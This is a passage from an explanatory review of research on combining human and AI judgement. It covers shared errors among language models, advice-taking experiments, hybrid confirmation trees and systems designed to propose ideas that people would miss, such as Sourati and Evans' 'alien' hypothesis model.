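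A diagnosis earned 1 point if it was listed first, half a point if second, a third of a point if third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on how accurate the doctor or AI had been on other cases. Suppose a doctor lists gout and then pseudogout, an AI lists pseudogout and then an infected joint, and both have equal weight. Pseudogout gets 1.5 points, gout 1 and infection 0.5, so the combined list puts pseudogout first.

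Adding one physician improved every model's results, and adding even the weakest model generally improved the physicians' results slightly. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and a physician had named it in 30% to 38% of those. Physicians left it out in 49% of cases, and the models named it in 31% to 51% of those.

Pooling works here partly because a case has thousands of possible diagnoses, so wrong answers tend to differ while right answers match and add up. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two people who both get it wrong always give the same answer. Zöller and colleagues also report that two models were more likely to make the same wrong first diagnosis than a model and a physician were.

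The size of the benefit is uncertain. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the editors of the app that supplied the cases may have favoured instructive cases over common, easy ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the gain as an upper bound on what clinics could expect.

### Mistakes that AI models share

AI models share many of their mistakes, so asking a second AI for another opinion may not catch the first one's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company overlapped more. More accurate models also overlapped more, even when different companies had built them, a trend Goel and colleagues also found.

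The trend may not mean that better models reason more alike. An accurate model misses mainly the hardest questions and those with a wrong answer key, where everyone may choose the same wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by comparing the wrong answers each pair of models shares with how often other models choose the same wrong answer to the same question.

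Whatever the cause, shared mistakes make agreement among models weak evidence:

- **Voting.** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
- **Panels of judges.** *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the information in a panel of nine AI judges at about 2.2 independent votes. By the standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), an average correlation of 0.39 would have that effect.
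- **Failures of every model at once.** *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 3.3% of a mixed set of questions. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs, 0.46, predicted 0.11%.
- **Forecasts.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 questions. Forecasts of yes-or-no events tend to produce high figures, as with Byun and Wilder's 0.96 for people and models.

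The overlap in errors varies between pairs of models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested AI judges that choose the better of two answers. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but at only 0.07 between a leading model and a model with downloadable weights. The leading models were more accurate, so a user who wants a more independent second opinion from an AI may have to accept a less accurate one.

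### What happens as AI becomes more accurate

A more accurate AI leaves people fewer of its errors to correct and can correct more of theirs. The table shows what would happen if people's accuracy stayed at 62.5% and they still correctly answered 36.7% of the questions the AI got wrong, as the unassisted committees did with Sonnet's errors.

| AI's accuracy | Only the people right | Share of people's mistakes that the AI gets right |
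|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 12.7% | 41% |
| 90% | 3.7% | 83% |
| 98% | 0.7% | 97% |

An AI that is right 98% of the time could correct about 95% of these people's mistakes even if they also made all of its errors. Making an adviser's errors less like people's therefore matters most on questions the AI often gets wrong. On questions it usually gets right, a more accurate AI is a better adviser even if its remaining errors are the same as its user's.

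As AI improves, people may get a smaller share of its errors right. Amoei and colleagues warn of "complementarity drift", in which a model improves on average while its remaining errors move to the cases that clinicians also get wrong. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems on 150 primary-care cases. All five systems gave a wrong first diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, so did every physician who answered. A physician could therefore have corrected all five systems in only one case. Eight cases are too few to establish a trend, but one in eight is well below the 30% to 38% of older models' errors that physicians got right.

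### Reasoning, information or attention?

An AI can catch a person's mistakes even if it reasons the same way. If both miss the same 10% of cases, but the person also slips at random on another 10%, the AI would correct half of the person's mistakes, and the error correlation would be 0.67 instead of 1. Xu and colleagues' participants spent about three minutes per question on average, and some questions were about entire short stories. The AI often did better by finding a detail in a long text that a person with more time might also have found.

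Access to information explains other differences. On a set of factual questions that required searching, Shi and colleagues' committees scored 80.4%. Sonnet and Gemini, which could search the web, scored 81.2% and 89.2%, while Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored 7.9%. People could have corrected about 80% of Qwen's mistakes, probably because they could look things up. When committees received three candidate answers from a version of Sonnet that could not search, their accuracy on these questions fell by about 26 points.

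Zöller and colleagues' study controls for information best, since physicians and models read the same text. The physicians and models still made different errors, so differences in information can't be the whole explanation. But the models always had to list five diagnoses, while physicians could stop at one, and some physicians may have been in a hurry.

Different methods can still produce the same errors. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment on 27 independently written versions of a computer program. In a million tests, the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for any method, just as some tumours are hard for both radiologists and AI to see.

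To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers could compare the AI with a second person who is equally accurate and has the same information and enough time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, lower than the 0.41 between people and models on the safety questions. The tasks differ, and a committee's vote cancels out individual errors, which tends to raise its correlation with a model. Still, the figures don't rule out that a person's mistakes differ as much from a colleague's as from an AI's.

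## Experiments in which people receive AI advice

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. Most used older kinds of AI that classify or predict rather than generate text.

The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues expressed every difference in standard deviations. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, which would put the average advised person ahead of about 74% of unadvised people. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. This second comparison is slightly biased against people with AI, because luck has often raised the better of two measured scores.

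| Kind of comparison | Pair's result compared with the better party alone |
|---|---|
| All 370 comparisons | −0.23 |
| The person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no clear difference. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to the AI in advance.

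The 2026 analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies. Human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that pairs have become worse. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so there is still fairly little evidence on whether pairs can outperform both the person and the AI working alone.

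Some details differed in the newer studies. People gained more when the AI explained itself, and pairs came closer to complementarity when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. These are only correlations. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspect that experiments give people too little chance to learn when to trust an AI. They reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, a person judged 30 cases in one session, without practice or ever being told the right answers. When people got explanations but no feedback, human–AI pairs did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. When people got both, pairs did about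 0.3 better, but that estimate comes from 24 comparisons and the true difference could be zero. No study in the set randomly varied whether people got feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

### Advisers that make people's mistakes

*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) tested whether an adviser should resemble the person it advises, which none of these averages show. First, 305 people answered 50 questions on one of three subjects: whether a face belonged to someone over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. Their answers showed which questions people find hard.

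The researchers then made artificial advisers by changing some of the correct answers to wrong ones. A human-like adviser was wrong on the questions that people found hardest, an opposite adviser was wrong on the questions that people found easiest, and a third was wrong at random. All three were equally accurate, with accuracy set either to that of a majority vote of people (60% to 76%, depending on the subject) or to 84%.

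Another 596 people answered each question, saw an adviser's answer and could then change their own. They learned the correct answer after each of the first 25 questions but not after the last 25, on which they could win or lose money. The last two columns of the table are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Adviser's errors | How often it contradicted the person | Contradictions accepted | Accepted when the adviser was right | Accepted when the adviser was wrong |
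|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 26% | 43% | 47% | 34% |
| Random | 44% | 31% | 37% | 21% |
| Opposite | 57% | 26% | 36% | 12% |

People accepted contradictions from the human-like adviser much more readily than from the opposite adviser. They also rated it as more useful, accurate and predictable, although it was no more accurate. The more often an adviser contradicted people, the less they followed it, as the trust model of Amin, Yin and Khanna predicts. But the advisers also differed in how absurd their mistakes looked, so how often they contradicted people may not be the whole reason.

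Despite this distrust, people became slightly more accurate with the opposite adviser than with the human-like one, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The published figures imply that the opposite adviser was right when the person was wrong on about 34% of questions, compared with about 19% for the human-like adviser. It therefore offered more corrections, which made up for the larger number that people failed to use.

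Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no evidence that an adviser's likeness to humans helps people tell good advice from bad, and their estimates suggest it makes this harder. When the opposite adviser contradicted people, they accepted its advice about three times as often when it was right as when it was wrong. For the human-like adviser, the ratio was only 1.4. This makes sense because the opposite adviser made its mistakes on easy questions, where people could recognise them. Mistakes that look absurd reduce people's trust in an adviser, but they also do less damage because people are less likely to accept them.

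Real advisers' mistakes rarely follow such a neat pattern, and the advisers tested here gave no reasons for their answers. The participants were online workers with no special training. A radiologist who has seen the same program make an odd mistake for years might judge that mistake differently.

### Matching the adviser's confidence to the person's

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) argues that even perfectly calibrated confidence from an AI adviser can fail to help people decide when to follow its advice. A sensible person trusts an answer more as their own confidence or the AI's rises. That works only if the answer becomes more likely to be correct as either one rises, a property the paper calls human-alignment. Human-alignment doesn't require the AI to be as confident as the person or to reason in the same way.

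*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea with a card game. The computer draws one card from a pile of 65. The player sees 21 cards from the pile, guesses whether the drawn card is red or black, and says how confident they are. The player then sees the AI's estimate of the probability that the card is red and can change the guess.

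Three groups of about 100 people received advice from the same AI but saw different cards. For example, the AI might give a 60% chance of red for two piles, one of which is 70% red and the other 50%. Players in the poorly matched group tended to see too few red cards from the first pile and too many from the second. They were more confident of red when red was less likely, and they couldn't tell this from the AI's advice, which was 60% for both piles. Of the other two groups, one saw unbiased cards and the other saw cards biased in the opposite direction.

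Among players whose first guess was the less likely colour, those in the two well-matched groups switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often than mismatched players. The researchers created the mismatch by misleading players, so this is evidence about people with misplaced confidence more than about different kinds of AI.

A fourth group, more relevant to the design of an adviser, saw the same misleading cards as the poorly matched group, but the researchers adjusted the AI's probabilities. They used 302 other players' games to work out how common red was at each combination of the player's confidence and the AI's. The adjustment raised the rate of good final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. It also gave the AI new information, since its probability now took account of the player's confidence.

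Matching may matter more over time. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that when the match is perfect, the best way to use the advice can be learned from fewer cases.

### Advisers with other viewpoints and skills

An adviser can also differ from a person in its politics. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomized trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with the help of either a neutral version of GPT-4o or one with a political slant. People with a slanted version performed better, engaged more with the task and showed less bias in their evaluations than people with the neutral one. The benefits were greater when the assistant's slant opposed the person's own views.

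Yet people underestimated how much the slanted assistants helped them and overestimated how much the neutral ones did. This gap between actual and perceived help closed when people had two assistants with slants on either side of their own views.

One explanation is that an obvious slant puts people on guard, so they think harder instead of copying the answer. In that case, an adviser that people trusted more might help them less. A slanted assistant may also bring up arguments that its user would have overlooked. The difference matters for design because a developer could make people think harder without changing the adviser's views.

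*Research note on AI as a partner*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business in Poland, describes unfinished experiments in which over 700 managers in the United States and Britain said whether they were strongest in interpersonal, technical or business skills. The researchers randomly assigned each manager an AI that specialised in one of the three. Compared with managers whose AI shared their strength, those whose AI had a different one said it helped more to fill gaps in their abilities. They found it no less familiar, though at first they rated it less useful.

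According to the note, these managers also performed better, but it gives no performance figures. How well supported people feel is a poor substitute for those figures, since participants in the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave higher ratings to the adviser that helped them slightly less. The Polish result is also easy to explain without any difference in reasoning, because a manager who is weak in accounting would obviously find an AI that knows accounting useful.

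### Recommendations or feedback

An adviser can comment on a person's own reasoning instead of supplying an answer. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with 21 people, most of them experienced investors. Each person built a portfolio from 31 investment funds and revised it twice, each time with a different assistant based on GPT-4o. One assistant recommended what to buy and sell. The other had the person write down a plan and the reasons for it, then inserted comments about risks or gaps.

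| | Recommendations | Feedback on the person's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Trades that reflected the AI's influence | 45% | 23% |
| Said it gave new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Said it was helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Felt confident in their decisions | 86% | 67% |
| Were satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |

The researchers measured influence differently for the two assistants. For the one that gave recommendations, influence was the share of trades that the AI had suggested, some of which people might have made anyway. For the one that gave feedback, it was the share of trades that weren't in the person's original plan.

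People who got feedback built portfolios that were spread slightly more evenly across countries, while people who got recommendations spread theirs slightly more evenly across industries. With only 21 participants, neither difference means much, and the researchers didn't test them statistically. They also made up the future prices, so participants' satisfaction with the results partly reflects how their chosen funds performed in an imaginary market. People who got feedback spent twice as long on the task, and the extra thought could have helped them even without an AI.

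Participants' answers about new insights are the most relevant to non-humanlike advice. Feedback starts from what the person already thinks, so it is easier to use but less likely to introduce an outside idea. Overall, participants were evenly split on which assistant they preferred.

### What the experiments varied

None of these experiments compared advisers that were equally accurate but reasoned differently.

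| Experiment | What differed | Was the adviser's accuracy held fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial advisers | Which questions the adviser got wrong | Yes |
| Card game | The cards people saw, or the AI's stated confidence | Yes, when only the cards differed |
| Slanted assistants | Political viewpoint | Unclear |
| Managers | The AI's area of skill | Unclear |
| Investors | The form of the help | Same model, but no single right answer |

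*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by varying the values an adviser cited for its recommendation, but it measured whom people chose to consult, not how good their decisions were. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to show people the reasons of two advisers that gave the same answers but reached them by different procedures. Any difference in the results would then come from how people responded to the reasoning. The existing experiments mainly show how people respond to unfamiliar errors, opinions and skills.

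### Asking a second person

An AI can also contribute to a decision without anyone seeing its advice. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their shared answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. On yes-or-no questions, the result is always the same as a majority vote of the AI and two people, but the second person is needed only when the first two judgments differ.

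*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with ordinary advice on 10 datasets from earlier experiments. These contained more than 41,000 human judgments on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and whether an offender would be arrested again. The researchers used judgments that people had made without AI to calculate what the tree would have decided for every possible pair of people.

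The tree was more accurate than people who received AI advice on all 10 sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It required a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. In another 16 comparisons, where the AI also gave explanations, the tree did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three worse results were for spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people alone were right 51% of the time and so were of little use for settling disagreements.

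The difference comes from cases where the person and the AI disagree. On average, the AI was right and the person wrong in about 21 of every 100 cases, and the reverse was true in about 13. The table uses the published averages to estimate how many of these 34 disagreements each method would settle correctly.

| Who settles the disagreement | AI was right (21 cases) | AI was wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
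|---|---|---|---|
| First person, without seeing the advice | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| First person, after seeing the advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A coin toss | 10.5 | 6.5 | 17 |
| Second person, without seeing the advice | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21 |
| The AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |

People who saw the advice settled disagreements hardly better than chance. The second person did better, but only as well as someone who always sided with the AI. These are averages, and the tree beat the AI alone on some datasets. Still, much of the tree's advantage over ordinary advice comes from giving more weight to an AI that was right 77% of the time.

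The second person also settled fewer disagreements correctly when the AI was wrong (47%) than when it was right (71%). The AI tended to make mistakes on cases that people also found hard. If the second person had been right 71% of the time in both situations, the total would have been about 24 instead of 21. An AI whose errors overlapped less with people's would therefore make the tree more accurate, even if nobody understood how it reasoned.

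The tree has a serious drawback for such an AI, though, because it can't produce an answer that no person would reach alone. If an AI detects a cancer that radiologists don't see, the second radiologist will probably miss it too, and the tree will reject the AI's answer. Advice at least gives the first radiologist a chance to look again at the spot the AI marked.

No one in these studies used the tree to make decisions. In a real hospital, the second doctor might guess that the case was disputed and judge it differently. The tree also uses more human labour than ordinary advice, so part of its advantage may come from having an extra person. People of average ability did 9.7 percentage points better in the tree than with advice when the second person was a top performer, but 3.3 points worse when the second person was a poor one. An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), identifies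 conditions under which the tree does worse than both the AI and a majority vote of people.

### Telling good advice from bad

Advised people can fail either by being too stubborn or by being unable to tell which advice is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well someone distinguishes a signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice. The measure of discrimination is

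d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It counts only cases in which the advice contradicts the person. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0, however much advice they accept.

On average, people accepted 34% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice. Those shares give a d′ of −0.41 − (−0.84) = 0.43, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong. They also rejected most of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. With the same d′ but no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice, they would have settled about 20 of the 34 disagreements correctly, up from 17.5. If their d′ had also been 1.5, they would have settled about 26 correctly. Persuading people to trust the AI more would therefore improve their decisions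 somewhat, but much less than helping them recognise its mistakes.

By the same measure, participants in the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had a d′ of about 0.8 with the opposite adviser and 0.3 with the human-like one. So an adviser with unfamiliar errors may be easier to correct, at least when it errs on questions people find easy.

People's trouble telling good advice from bad and their reluctance to accept advice also help explain why pairs in the 2024 analysis did worse than the better party when the AI was stronger. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 80%, with independent errors. If the person accepts advice at the average rates, the pair will be right about 75% of the time. If the accuracies are reversed, the pair will be right about 80% of the time, the same as the person alone. These habits therefore don't explain the gain that Vaccaro and colleagues found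 when people were stronger. That gain would require people to be better at choosing whom to believe on tasks they are good at, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest they are.

People can also accept too much advice. Xu and colleagues showed people an AI's two likeliest answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance, and people who saw its answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. In the study by Shi and colleagues, AI help made people worse at catching the AI's errors.

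People may judge AI advice by the wrong signs. In the question-answering games of *AI, Take the Wheel*, the best signs that an AI was right were coherent reasoning and an explanation that showed it had understood the question. People's trust depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Teams that were good at answering questions tended to ignore good advice, and weaker teams tended to accept bad advice. Even so, when teams started with the right answer, the AI misled them only 1.7% of the time.

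Some people use AI advice well. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers who checked whether a case met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with the AI generally did better than reviewers alone or the AI alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. Perhaps this is because reviewers can check each requirement against the documents.

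An adviser can also make the choice easier by offering a shortlist. In *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), a user proposes possible answers and an AI revises the list over several rounds. The user separately limits how often the AI may drop a correct answer the user had listed and how often it may fail to add one the user had missed. A doctor might let the AI drop a correct diagnosis in up to 5% of cases and fail to add one in up to 20%.

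The method adjusts the lists using the right answers to past cases and assumes nothing about how the person or the AI reasons. It stayed within the limits in simulated medical diagnosis and in picture puzzles with real people, and changing the limits changed people's accuracy in predictable ways. It works only where the right answer becomes known after each case. An AI could meet both limits by listing every possible answer, so the person still needs a short enough list and some way to choose from it.

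## AI systems built to propose what humans would miss

Telling a language model to reason differently from people rarely makes its errors differ from theirs, and *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* concludes that developers need new training objectives instead. Some researchers have designed systems from the start to estimate what people would think of, then look for good ideas that people would probably miss.

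The information scientist Don Swanson once connected by hand two sets of papers that no other scientist was in a position to connect. One set linked Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, to thick blood. The other reported that fish oil makes blood less thick. Swanson suggested that fish oil might ease Raynaud's, and experiments later supported the idea.

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, automate this kind of search, developing an approach that Sourati and Evans (2021) set out in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*. They count a discovery as the first published link between a material and a property, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. Their model begins by predicting which discoveries scientists will make:

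1. It starts from a property and picks a random paper that mentions it.
2. It picks a random author or material from that paper.
3. It picks another paper by that author or about that material, and continues in this way for up to 20 steps.
4. After 250,000 of these random walks, it deletes the authors and treats each remaining list of materials as a sentence. A standard language tool then scores materials as similar if they tend to appear near each other.
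5. It predicts that the 50 materials most similar to the property will be the next discoveries.

A step through an author represents what that person knows or could hear from a colleague. If two fields share no scientists, the walks rarely cross between them.

Using papers published before 2001, the model predicted discoveries about three energy-related properties roughly twice as accurately as a model that used only the text of abstracts. For COVID-19, 38% of the drugs it picked entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text-only model. A drug counted as a success once researchers registered a trial, whatever the trial found. The result therefore shows that the model can predict which drugs scientists will try, but it doesn't show whether the model can predict which ones will cure patients.

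### From predicting scientists to avoiding them

To find what scientists would miss, Sourati and Evans give each material two scores. The distance score measures how many steps separate it from the property in the network of papers and authors. The plausibility score measures how closely the published text associates the two. The model converts both scores to ranks and then to positions on a bell curve, so that a material ranked above 84% of the others scores about 1 and one in the middle scores 0. The final score is

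β × distance + (1 − |β|) × plausibility

A positive β favours materials that few specialists in the property are likely to consider, a negative β favours those they will probably study soon, and with a β of 0 the scientists have no effect on the choice.

Suppose there are two candidate treatments for Raynaud's. A drug that specialists already know has a plausibility of 1.0 and a distance of −0.5. Fish oil has a plausibility of 0.6 and a distance of 1.0.

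| β | Familiar drug | Fish oil |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

Fish oil ranks above the familiar drug once β reaches about 0.21. When β is 1, plausibility no longer counts, so a floor polish with a distance of 2 would rank above both.

Sourati and Evans then tested whether scientists would miss these "alien" hypotheses. As β rose, fewer of the model's suggestions appeared in later papers. For most properties, including 70% of the diseases, the suggestions that did appear also took longer to do so.

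It was harder to tell whether the suggestions were good, because nobody had tested most of them, so Sourati and Evans used theoretical estimates. They used calculations of electrical performance for materials that turn heat into electricity, and for drugs they measured how close the drug was to the disease in a network of interacting proteins. But a drug can act on the proteins involved in a disease without curing it.

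On average, these estimates did not fall much until β reached about 0.4, but the share of suggestions that scientists later published fell at lower values. Sourati and Evans conclude that a β of 0.2 to 0.3 works best. Results vary by disease, as these four show. Each cell gives the figures for a β of 0, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Disease | Suggestions that scientists later reported | Protein-network score |
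|---|---|---|
| Alopecia (hair loss) | 37%, 26%, 25% | 0.152, 0.165, 0.200 |
| Malaria | 7%, 4%, 0% | 0.241, 0.220, 0.129 |
| Endometriosis | 55%, 46%, 39% | 0.327, 0.314, 0.195 |
| Carcinoma | 15%, 12%, 10% | 0.163, 0.086, −0.176 |

Sourati and Evans highlight alopecia as a case where avoiding the crowd improved the suggestions. But for most diseases, the suggestions scored a little lower at a β of 0.2 than at 0. They also report that the model's suggestions often scored higher than scientists' actual discoveries. The comparison with a β of 0 is a better test of avoidance, though, because only β changes. It suggests that a little avoidance reduces quality only slightly, but not that it usually improves quality.

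### Searching for whole research ideas

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, apply the same approach to ideas for research on language models. Measuring distance through authors works poorly in this field, because its researchers publish on so many topics that almost any two concepts are within two steps of each other. Artiles and colleagues therefore built a different system:

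1. **Idea atoms.** A language model extracts the methods from 16,068 papers, and a clustering program groups them into 273 recurring concepts, such as representing computer code as a graph.
2. **Coherence.** A small neural network learns which atoms tend to occur together in a paper.
3. **Availability.** Another network learns to match some of an author's atoms with the rest of that author's work. It then compares each new combination with 39,791 authors and takes the median similarity of the ten closest. Using the median prevents one author who has written about everything from making a combination look available.
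4. **Ranking.** The system scores all 3.35 million combinations of three atoms, giving unavailability a weight of 0.7 and coherence 0.3. It keeps the top 300, and Claude Opus 4.7 turns them into research proposals.

One resulting proposal is to have a model train itself on puzzles generated by a formal grammar, while researchers test whether its explanations match what it computes.

Artiles and colleagues compared the system with random choice and with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose combinations from the same 273 atoms. Claude wrote up the proposals for every method. The first column of results shows the estimated number of distinct ideas in each set of 300.

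| Source of ideas | Distinct ideas | Human rating (out of 5) | Wins before an AI judge | Average rank of reports (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien sampler | 225 | 4.03 | 56% | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | 4.03 | 49% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 3.68 | 54% | 0.50 |
| Random choice | 250 | 3.75 | 41% | 0.30 |

Claude and the sampler differ most clearly in variety. When Claude chose one combination at a time, it included the same interpretability tool in 43% of its ideas. When it listed all 300 at once, the number of distinct ideas rose to 198, so a better prompt removes much of the sampler's advantage.

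Ten people with postgraduate degrees each rated one idea from each source. They gave the sampler's ideas 3.9 for novelty, Claude's 3.8 and the random ones 3.6, but these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small, and they claim an advantage for the sampler's whole set of ideas, not for a typical idea in it.

The AI judge, GPT-5.5, compared pairs of ideas and picked the one that was plausible but less likely to occur to researchers. This test favours the sampler, which was built to produce such ideas. When Artiles and colleagues kept only the better half of each source's ideas, the sampler's win rate rose to 72%, but they had used the same judge's earlier choices to identify the better half.

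For the last column, AI agents ran small experiments on ten ideas from each source and wrote reports, which GPT-5.5 then ranked. The sampler had the best average rank, although Claude's median rank was slightly better. The experiments also tended to drift towards familiar methods. Two of Claude's ten original ideas concerned interpretability, but eight of its ten final reports did, compared with none of the sampler's.

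How far to trust an AI judge depends on what it is judging. To check GPT-5.5, Artiles and colleagues had 50 people with relevant expertise compare pairs of reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with them 68% of the time, while they agreed with one another 58% of the time. But this check covered only finished reports. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated hypotheses that were based on the scientists' own papers. Ratings by three older AI systems correlated with the scientists' ratings at 0.35 or less. The rankings of reports are therefore better evidence than the contest between ideas.

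Two of the sampler's developers also co-founded the company that funded the work, which sells research-discovery tools.

### Training a model to be strong where people are weak

An adviser can also make up for people's weaknesses on ordinary questions with known answers. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained a classifier together with a rule for when to ask a person. They used recorded human answers, so the system could learn where people tend to go wrong. During training, its prediction is

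q × (human's answer) + (1 − q) × (model's answer)

where q is the weight on the human. The system learns both q and the model's answers, and pays a small penalty for relying on the human.

Suppose two tissue slides both show cancer, but a pathologist recognises it only on the first. The system has learned to rely on the pathologist only for slides like that one.

| Slide | Human's answer | q | Combined chance of cancer if the model says 20% | If the model says 80% |
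|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cancer | 0.9 | 92% | 98% |
| Second | Healthy | 0.1 | 18% | 72% |

Improving the model's answer barely matters on the first slide but matters a lot on the second, so training focuses on cases like the second, even if the model gets worse at cases people handle well.

Wilder and colleagues tested this on classifying galaxies and on detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The combined systems did better than people or machines alone. Joint training changed which errors the model made, and it helped most when the model was too limited to learn the whole task or when one kind of mistake was much worse than another. A large model that can master a task has less need to specialise. In these systems, the machine also decides when to consult the person, the reverse of how people use an AI adviser.

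*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to read a text, such as a radiology report, alongside an existing recommendation and point out findings that the recommendation hasn't taken into account. The model earns a reward if a finding would lead to a better decision than the recommendation alone.

For example, suppose an image program puts a patient's chance of heart trouble at 40%, and a doctor orders further tests above 50%. The report mentions an enlarged heart, but the program has already accounted for that, so the chance stays at 40% and the model gets no reward for pointing it out. The report also mentions fluid around the lungs, which raises the chance to 70%. If the patient does have heart trouble, the model gets a reward for pointing out the fluid. It gets none for findings that aren't in the report, but it does get one for staying silent when it has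 nothing useful to add.

Guo and colleagues hid some findings from a recommendation and report that the trained model recovered them. The model also improved people's decisions in a controlled study of online content moderation. For the radiology task, the only evidence from people came from interviews with two doctors.

The existing recommendation can come from a person. For example, after reaching a verdict, a radiologist could use such a model to look for overlooked evidence, and could check each finding in the report.

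### Why avoiding human ideas requires a model of them

All of these systems use records of what people do. Sourati and Evans use authors' publications, Wilder and colleagues use past answers, and Guo and colleagues use the recommendation the model is meant to improve. Without such a record, a system can't distinguish an overlooked idea from an ordinary one.

A system's model of people also has to be accurate. Sourati and Evans predicted both discoveries and the scientists who would make them. For two of the energy-related properties, 40% of the 50 authors they ranked highest made a discovery within a year. Artiles and colleagues tested their availability model on authors who weren't in its training data. Given an author's other work, it picked the author's own unpublished combination of concepts over another author's about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its estimates of what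 people can reach are therefore rough. It also doesn't account for private reading and abandoned projects, so specialists may already know some of its "alien" ideas.

Bao and colleagues trained a model on scientists' ratings, and 62% to 69% of the time it correctly predicted which of two ideas a scientist would rate higher. A developer could use such a model to find ideas that scientists would underrate, but would also need a separate measure of how good the ideas are.

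A good model of scientists can also help someone beat them to discoveries they were about to make. Sourati and Evans warn that a negative β could turn their system into such a "scoop-machine".

Even the measures of quality are partly based on human work. Plausibility and coherence both come from patterns in published papers, so these systems look for new combinations of familiar concepts. They are what Duede and Evans call cultural aliens. None of them could recognise a good idea that depended on a concept no paper had used.

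### Are unexplored ideas unexplored because they are bad?

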